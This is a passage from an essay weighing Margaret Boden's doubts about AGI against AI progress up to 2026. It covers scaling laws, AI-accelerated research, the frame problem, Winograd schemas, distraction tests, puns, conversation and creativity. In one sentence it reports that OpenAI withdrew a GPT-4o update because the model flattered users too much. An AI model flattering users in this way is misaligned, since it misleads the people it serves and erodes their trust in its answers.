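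The most serious limitation of METR's time horizons is the kind of task used to measure them. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the human times had no prior knowledge of the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to a day's work by a new contractor, which is often much less than an experienced employee achieves in a day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside the companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the reply that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the companies' figures too low. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat a 16-hour horizon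 as the ability to do any two-day job.

The measure shows that AI has moved rapidly from small pieces of work to whole projects in one group of occupations, but it cannot show that the same system could bring up a child or run a hospital ward, both of which Boden's conception of AGI would include.

### Learning in place of theory

Trends do not explain why the methods work, and Boden thought no method could work without a theory of the mind. The most direct answer to her is "The Bitter Lesson", a short online essay from 2019 by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued that general methods that use more computing power have always proved the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He named two such methods, search and learning.

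In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching a huge number of positions. In Go, researchers moved from using human knowledge to combining search with learning from self-play. Speech recognition moved from rules about words and the human vocal tract to statistics, and then to deep learning. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with networks that find their own. In each case, Sutton thought, building in human knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but later held progress back.

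Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them and build in only the methods by which a machine can discover that complexity for itself. Boden also thought that the mind was extremely complex, but she took this as a reason to expect a long wait for artificial general intelligence.

Sutton's history is somewhat selective. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it also depended on a method for ignoring hopeless lines and on grandmasters' advice on how to judge positions. Hardware alone could not have overcome the combinatorial explosion that Boden described. Sutton's lesson is better understood as a claim that the ideas that last are those that keep improving results as computers get faster.

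### Scaling laws

A year later researchers found that the benefit of more computing power was surprisingly regular. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word or fragment that really comes next. If the model gives that fragment a probability of one quarter, for example, the loss on it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The average loss fell as a power law:

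L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

*C* is the computing power used in training, and *C₀* is a constant. Using ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much computing power. Similar laws held for the size of the network and the amount of text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in 2022. They included a minimum loss of about 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and showed that the network and its training text should grow together. Their formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a network with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments of text. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

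Even a small improvement in prediction can require a lot of knowledge. To predict the name that follows "the murderer was" on the last page of a detective story, a model has to use the clues. Proponents of scaling hoped that the easiest way for a model to predict all kinds of text would be to acquire the abilities that went into writing it. This largely worked for breadth of knowledge, as the comparison with CYC showed.

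A scaling law describes a pattern in the data that may not continue. It also predicts a model's loss, whereas Boden was interested in what a machine can do. No one has a formula for the loss at which a model will become a competent scientist.

Sutton himself came to doubt that language models were the right way to apply his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to imitate what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. In his view, they have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action was right, and they stop learning once training ends. He expected systems that learn continually from experience to overtake language models, which would then become another example of the bitter lesson because they rely so heavily on human knowledge. He also said that anyone who understood how a squirrel learns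 would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton's criticism fits the early models better than those of 2026. Developers now use reinforcement learning to reward a model for a correct proof or a program that passes its tests, so it does learn from the results of its actions, at least during training. His point about continual learning still mostly holds. A model can keep notes and read them later, but its weights normally stay the same after release, whereas a person who starts a new job keeps learning on the job.

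### Powerful ideas and powerful hardware

Some of the best support for Boden's remark that AI needs "powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware" comes from people who build large models. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

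In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to compare old and new models directly. Ho and colleagues used models that had taken several benchmarks to link the benchmarks together, and placed them all on a single scale with the models. They then compared the models' positions with the computing power used to train them. According to the research group Epoch AI, the result is that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same level, which compounds to a factor of 216 over three years. The exact figure depends on which models the researchers compare, since some companies use computing power much less efficiently than others.

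Kaplan's comparison of individual models shows how much a new idea can add. He used Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability scale, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same loss after their initial training on text (about 0.904 and 0.902), but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. The main difference was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to reason at length. GPT-4.5 had no such training and scored only 137, despite a much lower loss of 0.876. The better training method therefore raised the score by 22 points, compared with 10 for the lower loss.

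So Boden was right that hardware would not be enough. But she expected the missing ideas to come from a theory of human psychology, and the record on that is mixed. Psychologists did contribute to the foundations. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, and another psychologist, David Rumelhart, helped establish the standard way of training multilayer networks in 1986. Reinforcement learning drew on experiments with animals, and Sutton's first degree was in psychology.

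The advances of the last decade owe much less to the study of the mind. The transformer uses attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of a text against the others, but its designers mainly wanted a network that could process a whole passage at once on modern chips. Much of the later improvement came from better selection of training text, more efficient arithmetic and more stable training procedures. Reasoning models solve problems in steps, like the people Newell and Simon studied by asking them to think aloud, but the models' developers did not program in any account of how people think. Ideas mattered as much as Boden said they would, but none of them was a theory of the whole mind.

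### The money

Boden doubted that anyone would pay for AGI. At the time, the obvious comparison was the Human Brain Project, which received about €600 million over ten years. In 2025 alone, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, roughly what 750,000 American homes use.

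Companies can earn money before they reach AGI by selling each unfinished version, and they use the prospect of better ones to raise more. This makes the funding larger than Boden imagined, but also dependent on investors' confidence. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. If sales disappoint, spending could fall well before anyone reaches AGI.

### AI that does AI research

AI has taken over some of the work of building AI, but self-improvement has so far been more gradual than Good imagined. Anthropic reports that models could reproduce the results of published research papers about 20% of the time in 2024, and that fifteen months later they had nearly saturated the test. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would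 take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on these agents, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that agents worked 3.1 days for every day a researcher worked. This measures how much the agents work, not how much they achieve, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures from November that show uneven results. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved running models efficiently.

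METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, gives a cleaner comparison. It randomly assigned participants one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times between two models released in the same year, although on a single task with an easily measured result.

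#### Has progress doubled?

The most striking evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on interviews and internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion is that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

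If it is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capabilities depend on both better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally accounts for half of the growth. If the growth in computing power stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

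progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and tripling the progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Since ideas also become harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about computing power. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments too, and those extra experiments explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a slightly different formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times as much labour if computing power is fixed, but only 4.2 times as much if it doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself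 is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR had estimated 80%.

A year of faster growth does not prove that AI will keep speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index also began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, when AI could do very little AI research. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so a single good idea can double the pace of progress for a while. The evidence does show that AI already helps its developers substantially, which is more than Boden expected but much less than Good described.

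#### What could slow it down

One obstacle, according to Tadepalli's formula, is that researchers who already have more ideas than they can test gain little from additional ones. Testing takes time as well as equipment. Luuk simulated agents that search for useful hypotheses and differ only in how often they pick a good one. An agent that chose perfectly needed about 9 units of time when each test was quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Intelligence reduces the number of wasted tests, but it cannot speed up a drug trial or the growth of a crop. Luuk accepts that this limit on progress is weak in purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. Even so, training a large model takes weeks or months, and some ideas can be judged only at full size.

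According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

Judgement may be the hardest part to automate, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. An AI that can run a thousand experiments overnight still needs someone to judge which are worth running. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by these results, and he welcomed this testing but wanted much more of it.

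## Can machines tell what is relevant?

Choosing which experiments are worth running is one form of a problem that AI researchers encountered in the 1960s, when they first tried to make programs reason about everyday actions. People know a great deal, yet they can usually tell which few facts matter at a given moment. Boden thought machines were very bad at this and regarded it as a major obstacle to AGI.

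### The frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to prove, in formal logic, that a series of actions would have a certain result. In one example, somebody looks up a telephone number and dials it to start a conversation. The proof failed until they added the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

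The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example, which can be illustrated with a robot and a red box in a house. The programmer has given the robot two rules: painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object puts it in the new place. The robot paints the box blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the box is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule rules out the possibility that moving a box changes its colour. The programmer therefore has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting an object doesn't change its position.

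Logicians call these extra statements frame axioms. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so the programmer needs nearly one axiom for every combination of an action and a fact. With 10 actions and 100 facts, that is up to about 1,000 axioms. In *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) count about twice as many because they use separate axioms for what stays true and what stays false.

An obvious remedy is a general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion, and the rule has to give way whenever someone thinks of an exception, such as moving the box into a pot of paint. In the 1980s researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics, which allow a program to withdraw conclusions. McCarthy (1985) thought this work had essentially solved the frame problem, and he wanted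 another name for the broader difficulties that philosophers had begun to discuss under the same heading.

In 1991 the logician Ray Reiter published a solution that stays within classical logic. Reiter's method starts from each fact and lists the actions that could change it, so nobody has to list what each action leaves alone. Every changeable fact F gets one "successor-state axiom":

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

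Here *s* is a situation and do(a, s) is the situation after action *a*. P covers every way an action can make F true, and N covers every way an action can make it false. So F is true afterwards if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. Only painting can change the colour of the box, so the blue box is still blue after it is moved to the garden. The same axiom gives the right answer for every other action that is not painting. Brachman and Levesque's version needs one axiom for each fact, one for each action to state when it is possible, and some statements that differently named actions are different. For the robot with 10 actions and 100 facts, that means about 110 main axioms instead of 1,000.

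The method is limited because it assumes that the programmer has listed every way each fact can change, and that every action has a definite result. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, also distinguishes stating the facts from reasoning with them. A program with short axioms may still have to carry every unchanged fact forward, one by one, after each action. But later researchers have dealt with many of these complications, and the technical problem is no longer a serious obstacle.

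### Why relevance is harder

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about three robots to show that a deeper problem remained. The first robot, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that information but failed to work out that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb with it. Its successor, R1D1, is built to deduce the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, is built to sort relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore until its bomb explodes too.

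Reiter's axioms would save R1 only if the programmer had remembered that a bomb moves with whatever it is standing on. A programmer who lists every such connection has already made the judgements of relevance for the robot. Listing them all is possible in a small, closed world such as a warehouse, but hardly in an ordinary kitchen. Dennett observed that even making a midnight sandwich depends on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. We know far too many such facts to check them one at a time.

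Relevance also depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now easier to fill. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A programmer might write rules for which facts matter in each context, but then the robot has to recognise the context, which it can do only by noticing the relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus saw the same endless regress here as in rules for driving a car.

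The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no boundary drawn in advance could separate relevant from irrelevant knowledge, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to anything else. Even tree rings, for instance, can bear on astronomy. In 2012, physicists found traces of a burst of radiation from space in the rings of Japanese cedars that were alive in 775. Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and considered it a fundamental barrier to computational explanations of how people form beliefs.

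Other researchers thought that Fodor had set the standard too high. Steven Pinker replied in *So how does the mind work* that Fodor had confused common sense with what the whole scientific community achieves over centuries. No individual has to notice every connection. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, agreed that their own theory did not solve the problem as Fodor defined it, but they advised against taking that definition too seriously. People often stop thinking too soon and miss things they had the information to work out, as beginners at chess do. Fodor answered that this does not explain how people decide when to stop.

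Pinker's reply lowers the target for AGI, since a machine only has to judge relevance about as well as a person. That is still hard, because people's rough judgements are usually good, and for decades nobody could write a program that judged nearly as well outside a narrow field.

### Boden's examples

Boden widened the frame problem in the same way as Dennett and Fodor. On pages 43–44 of the 2016 book she traces it to programs' lack of a human sense of relevance. A programmer can avoid the problem where all the consequences of every action are known, as in some technical fields, but not in everyday life. She returns to the subject on page 55 and, in discussing language, on pages 64–67.

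In her best example, a young man picking blackberries alone gathers ten pounds an hour and a young woman eight, and the question is how much they will gather together. Addition gives 18 pounds, but Boden thought the total might be more, if they were showing off to each other, or more probably a good deal less. Seeing this requires knowledge about young people and flirting that isn't in the question. According to Calum Chace's blog, when she gave the example in Cambridge she used 30 and 20 pounds a day, and contrasted the computer's answer of 50 with an adult's wry smile.

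Some of Boden's other examples, such as NELL's ignorance about string, are about missing knowledge as much as relevance. Watson had plenty of information about the Bible but did not infer that parents would avoid calling a baby Judas. A person who knows the story of the betrayal can infer this without looking up a list of popular names.

She also told the Cambridge audience a joke that her young granddaughter liked: "What do you call two robbers in an underwear shop? A pair of nickers." To get the joke, a listener has to know that "nick" is British slang for "steal", hear that "nickers" sounds like "knickers", and notice that both meanings suit the shop. Boden said her granddaughter enjoyed the adults' mock horror without understanding the joke, and that no AI system could understand it either. Some of the audience were not convinced, and a vigorous debate followed about whether AI would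 learn to take account of relevance and context.

They had good reason to object. Each example showed something that programs of the time could not do, but did not explain why a later program could not do it. The blackberry question is also a doubtful test, because the right answer depends on who is asking. In an arithmetic lesson the answer is 18, and a teacher would mark an answer about flirting wrong.

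### How language models pick out what matters

A language model does not keep a list of facts like R1's. It represents each token as a vector, a long row of numbers, and repeatedly adjusts each vector to suit its context. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) describes the main step, self-attention, as a weighted sum of the vectors of the surrounding words. The weights come from scores that measure how well each word fits what the current word needs:

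wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose that, for the word "bank" in "the boat drifted to the bank", "boat" scores 2, "drifted" scores 1 and "the" scores 0. Ignoring the other words, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The vector for "bank" moves mostly toward boats and water, and the later stages of the network process it as the side of a river. In a sentence about a loan, other words would score highly, and the same procedure would move the vector toward the financial meaning. Training adjusted the scoring until it helped the model predict text, without a programmer writing a rule that connects boats with banks.

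A real model does this many times, with separate sets of weights that can track different things, such as grammar or what a pronoun refers to. In a way it does what R2D1 did, since it computes a weight for every earlier word, including the irrelevant ones. For a document of 100,000 tokens, each set of weights requires scoring about 5 billion pairs of tokens. But each score takes a short calculation, the chips do huge numbers of them at once, and an irrelevant word gets a weight near zero.

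General knowledge, by contrast, is mostly stored in the network's weights, as associations formed during training, rather than in the text the model is reading. A model of a given size does about the same amount of calculation for each new token however many facts it has learned, so it never has to search through them and reject the useless ones. That removes much of the computational difficulty that defeated R1D1. It also makes Fodor's point about boundaries less of a problem, because an association can link any two subjects. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the progress since 2017 to this sensitivity to context and to a design that made much larger models practical to train.

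#### Solved or avoided?

One can reasonably argue that the problem has largely gone away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much of the problem's importance came from the assumption that a mind stores its beliefs as something like sentences and reasons over them. A system that does not store beliefs this way does not have to decide which sentences to revise.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Oka turned the frame problem into a written task and gave it to 13 language models, five times each, without worked examples. Oka scored the answers on qualities such as how well they filtered information. Several commercial models scored highly every time, while the open models' scores varied. This is fairly weak evidence that the models can tell what is relevant. Philosophers have been writing about Dennett's robots for forty years,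 so a model could have learned what a good answer looks like, and a written task leaves out most of what a robot in a real room would have to ignore.

Critics reply that language models avoid the problem. Dreyfus made a similar objection to the simple mobile robots of the 1980s and 1990s, which he thought "finesse rather than solve" it because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. According to *Machines of Meaning* (2024), language models face a "prediction frame problem". They depend on the data and set of symbols they started with, and cannot keep learning as language changes. This is true of the network's weights, but a user can define a new word in a conversation and the model will usually then use it correctly, so the limit is less strict than the paper suggests.

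Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that an organism has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before it can apply any rule, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. In their view, the ability comes from the way living things maintain themselves, and even bacteria have it. If they are right, machines should do badly whenever nobody has defined the problem for them. Yet programming agents now often succeed with vague requests, such as finding out why a website is slow, where they have to pick out the few important files among thousands. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that people selected the training examples and wrote the request, so living beings had already done part of the work of defining the problem. That is true, but new employees also rely on other people to choose their training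 examples and tell them what is needed.

Dennett and Fodor wanted to know how a mind tells what is relevant. A trained network gives them little help, since its makers can't explain in any detail how it does so either. Boden wanted that explanation too, but she also used the relevance problem as a reason to expect no AGI for a very long time. Whether that prediction holds depends only on how well machines perform. Engineers have greatly improved performance without the explanation, which weakens her premise that they needed a theory first.

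### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

Researchers once hoped that a test of pronouns would show whether a machine had common sense. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had given an example in 1972. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to use knowledge about objects and containers.

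At a public contest in 2016, the year of Boden's book, the best program got 58% right, when guessing would have scored about 45%. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90% on the standard set of 273 sentences by further training an existing language model on WinoGrande, their own collection of about 44,000 similar problems. They had filtered WinoGrande to remove sentences with easy verbal clues. The model scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023.

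Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that about one in seven of the original sentences could be solved from word associations alone. If a tree has fallen on a roof and someone needs to get "it" repaired, "it" must be the roof, because people rarely talk about repairing trees. Levesque had tried to exclude such sentences. In a later history of the challenge, Vid Kocijan and colleagues, who included Gary Marcus, accepted that language models had beaten it, but not that the models had common sense in general. Their caution was sensible, but the result is still important because it showed that a program could solve these sentences without a large store of explicit knowledge, which many experts before 2018 had thought necessary.

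### Irrelevant details

Choosing between two nouns is easier than noticing that part of a question is irrelevant. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-NoOp, a set of school arithmetic problems with an added clause that sounds important but does not affect the answer. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

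Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small model and the worst affected, by about 32 for GPT-4o, and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question hardly helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training rather than really reasoning.

That is a possible explanation, but children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six used the numbers to produce an age. Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a purpose, so both children and models learn to use them all. GSM-NoOp tests whether a machine ignores details it shouldn't use, while Boden's blackberry question tests whether it uses something it shouldn't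 ignore. A machine with a good sense of relevance has to pass both kinds of test, which it can't do through a fixed habit of trusting or distrusting extra details.

Reasoning models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. A few such additions raised the error rate of DeepSeek's R1 from about 1.5% to 4.5%. The same year Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added an irrelevant statement about the probability that the fruits were particular varieties. The longer the Claude models of the time reasoned, the more often they used the probability in their answers. OpenAI's models were less easily distracted, but were more likely to mistake a simple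 question for a famous puzzle it resembled. Reasoning models therefore face a practical form of Hamlet's problem, because they have to learn when more thinking will make an answer worse.

Models can also miss a fact because nobody mentions it. One question that spread online in February 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. The distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. The software company Opper put the question to 53 models, and 42 of them chose walking. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five models were right every time. In a comparison survey of 10,000 people, about 72% chose driving, though some people may have answered carelessly.

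SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions about everyday situations, shows how fast such failures are becoming rarer. The best model scored about 42% in the autumn of 2024 and 76% in November 2025, against an average of 84% for a small group of people. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and the leading ones may now answer any particular question correctly, especially after thousands of people have discussed the answer online. But a prominent, irrelevant detail may still mislead a model that solves very difficult problems, and it is hard to predict when.

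### Puns

Jokes that depend on sound, like Boden's knickers joke, are difficult for models. A text model learns how words sound only indirectly, from rhymes, spelling mistakes and written descriptions of pronunciation. Tyler Loakman and colleagues (2025) collected 600 jokes of four kinds, including puns on words that merely sound alike and jokes about current events, and wrote a good explanation of each. None of the models they tested, including reasoning models, could reliably explain jokes of all four kinds.

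In *Pun Unintended*, also from 2025, Alessandro Zangari and colleagues replaced the key word in real puns to test whether models could tell that the pun was gone. "Old LLMs never die, they just lose their attention" is a pun on the mechanism described above. When the researchers changed "attention" to "ukulele", a model still called the sentence a pun, on the grounds that "ukulele" sounds a bit like "you-kill-LLM". On the hardest sets of altered sentences, models' success at telling puns from non-puns fell to about 20%.

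Models explain many puns correctly, so Boden was wrong that an AI system could not explain a joke like her granddaughter's. But she was right to be suspicious of a performance that only resembles a joke. The models in this experiment had learned what puns usually look like, much as the child had learned that her joke made adults laugh, so a good test has to include sentences that look funny but are not.

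### The "sheer fantasy" remark

In January 2018, Boden told Bealing that rich and subtle conversation between a machine and an educated person was "sheer fantasy". This went further than her usual forecasts. In O'Connell (2017), *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*, she had doubted only that AGI would arrive within this century. She gave the same reason there, that people did not realise "how rich and subtle human thinking is".

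In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego published the best-known experiment on machine conversation since then, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each questioner exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were students and people recruited online. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang, questioners chose it as the human 73% of the time. They chose Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

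The study is sound, but it does not test what Boden described, because five minutes of small talk is neither rich nor subtle. The result also depended heavily on the instructions, since GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time when it was not told to play the shy character. A machine can pass by sounding casual and saying little, and it can fail by knowing too much, though that would hardly make it a worse conversation partner for an educated person.

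Ordinary use is better evidence. A reader can now spend an hour discussing *Middlemarch* with a leading model, object to its reading of Dorothea's marriage, and get a reply that addresses the objection and refers to the right chapters. Such a conversation can be richer than many between people. Boden said that machines would never converse in this way, and she was wrong, because they could about five years later.

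In her British Academy interview later in 2018, Boden said that programs relied on canned phrases or on statistics about which words tend to appear together. Language models also rely on statistics, though of a much more elaborate kind. Someone could defend her by insisting that a conversation is rich only if both sides understand it, but that would turn a claim about performance into one about understanding, and no conversation, however good, could then have proved her wrong.

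Her doubts about subtlety have held up better than her doubts about richness. A good conversation partner has to notice when the other person has left out something important or got it wrong, but models still tend to agree too readily with users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

Boden gave O'Connell a harder case than a literary discussion. A robot nanny is watching *Bambi* with a child when Bambi's mother is shot. Boden said that programmers could cheat by preparing a response only if they knew beforehand which film the child would watch. Current models can respond to almost any film without preparation, which removes that part of the difficulty. But the robot nanny would also have to judge from a small child's face and silence whether to talk, wait or fetch a parent, and written tests of common sense measure very little of that ability.

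## Can machines be creative in Boden's three senses?

The relevance problem also shaped Boden's view of machine creativity. She thought programs could easily produce new ideas but were bad at telling which ones were good. But she never denied that machines could be creative, and in 2017 she told O'Connell that they already had been. Her example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had found moves "that had eluded humans".

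### The three kinds

In her 2016 book (pp. 67–71), Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to the person who has it, and also H-creative, for "historical", if nobody has had it before. A pupil who works out for herself why there is no largest prime number has a P-creative idea, although Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago. Boden concentrated on P-creativity because she wanted to know how a mind produces new ideas, and every H-creative idea is also P-creative. She understood value broadly, and in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) she lists interesting, useful, beautiful, simple and richly complex among its meanings.

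Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Macbeth, for example, speaks of sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". Sleep and knitting are both familiar, but few people would think to combine them.

Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting, a cuisine or a branch of chemistry. The style has rules, mostly unspoken, and the explorer finds new things that the rules allow. An Impressionist who paints a new river scene is exploring, and so is a chemist who makes a new molecule in a known family. Boden thought even Mozart spent most of his time exploring.

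Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. In the 19th century, August Kekulé had to drop the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could suggest that benzene is a ring. His suggestion opened up an area of chemistry that others explored for years. Boden gives an example from painting in an essay for IAI, a philosophy website. A portrait in profile could show only one eye until the Cubists abandoned the rule that a picture has a single viewpoint.

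By these definitions, AlphaGo's play was exploratory, since the rules of Go stayed the same. The British Academy Review reports that one of its moves against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 made him leave the room for fifteen minutes before he replied. Lee later used the move in his own games.

### The limits Boden saw

Boden thought combination was harder for a computer than transformation, though most people assume the reverse. A program can join words at random for ever, but keeping only the apt combinations takes a great deal of knowledge. To see why Macbeth's line about sleep knitting up "the ravelled sleeve of care" works, a reader has to know that people knit to mend clothes as well as to make them, and that worry wears a person down as use wears out a sleeve. Boden's 1998 paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence* predicted that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than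 evaluating them. In her essay for IAI, she wrote that programmers had no clear criteria for relevance and that she was "not holding [her] breath" for any.

Machines had done better at exploration, but people had to supply the rules of the style. The painter Harold Cohen began developing AARON, a program that draws and colours pictures, in the late 1960s. Major galleries exhibited its work, and Cohen called himself a first-class colourist but AARON a "world-class" one. The composer David Cope spent 25 years building the musical database for Emmy, a program that wrote convincing pieces in the styles of Bach, Chopin and Scott Joplin. In her 2016 book, Boden says that a machine's exploration would be "all its own work" only if it could analyse styles for itself.

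Transformation was also possible if a program could alter its own rules. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, noted that most programs could not, because they had no internal map of their rules. The exceptions used genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a program's rules and keep the variants that do best. Karl Sims used one in 1991 to breed images. His system could place one image-making program inside another, and the offspring often looked nothing like their parents, so no style lasted long enough to be explored. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes and got images he could not have imagined but that were still recognisably in his style. In Sims's system, a person also had to choose which images to breed from, because the program had no criteria for judging them.

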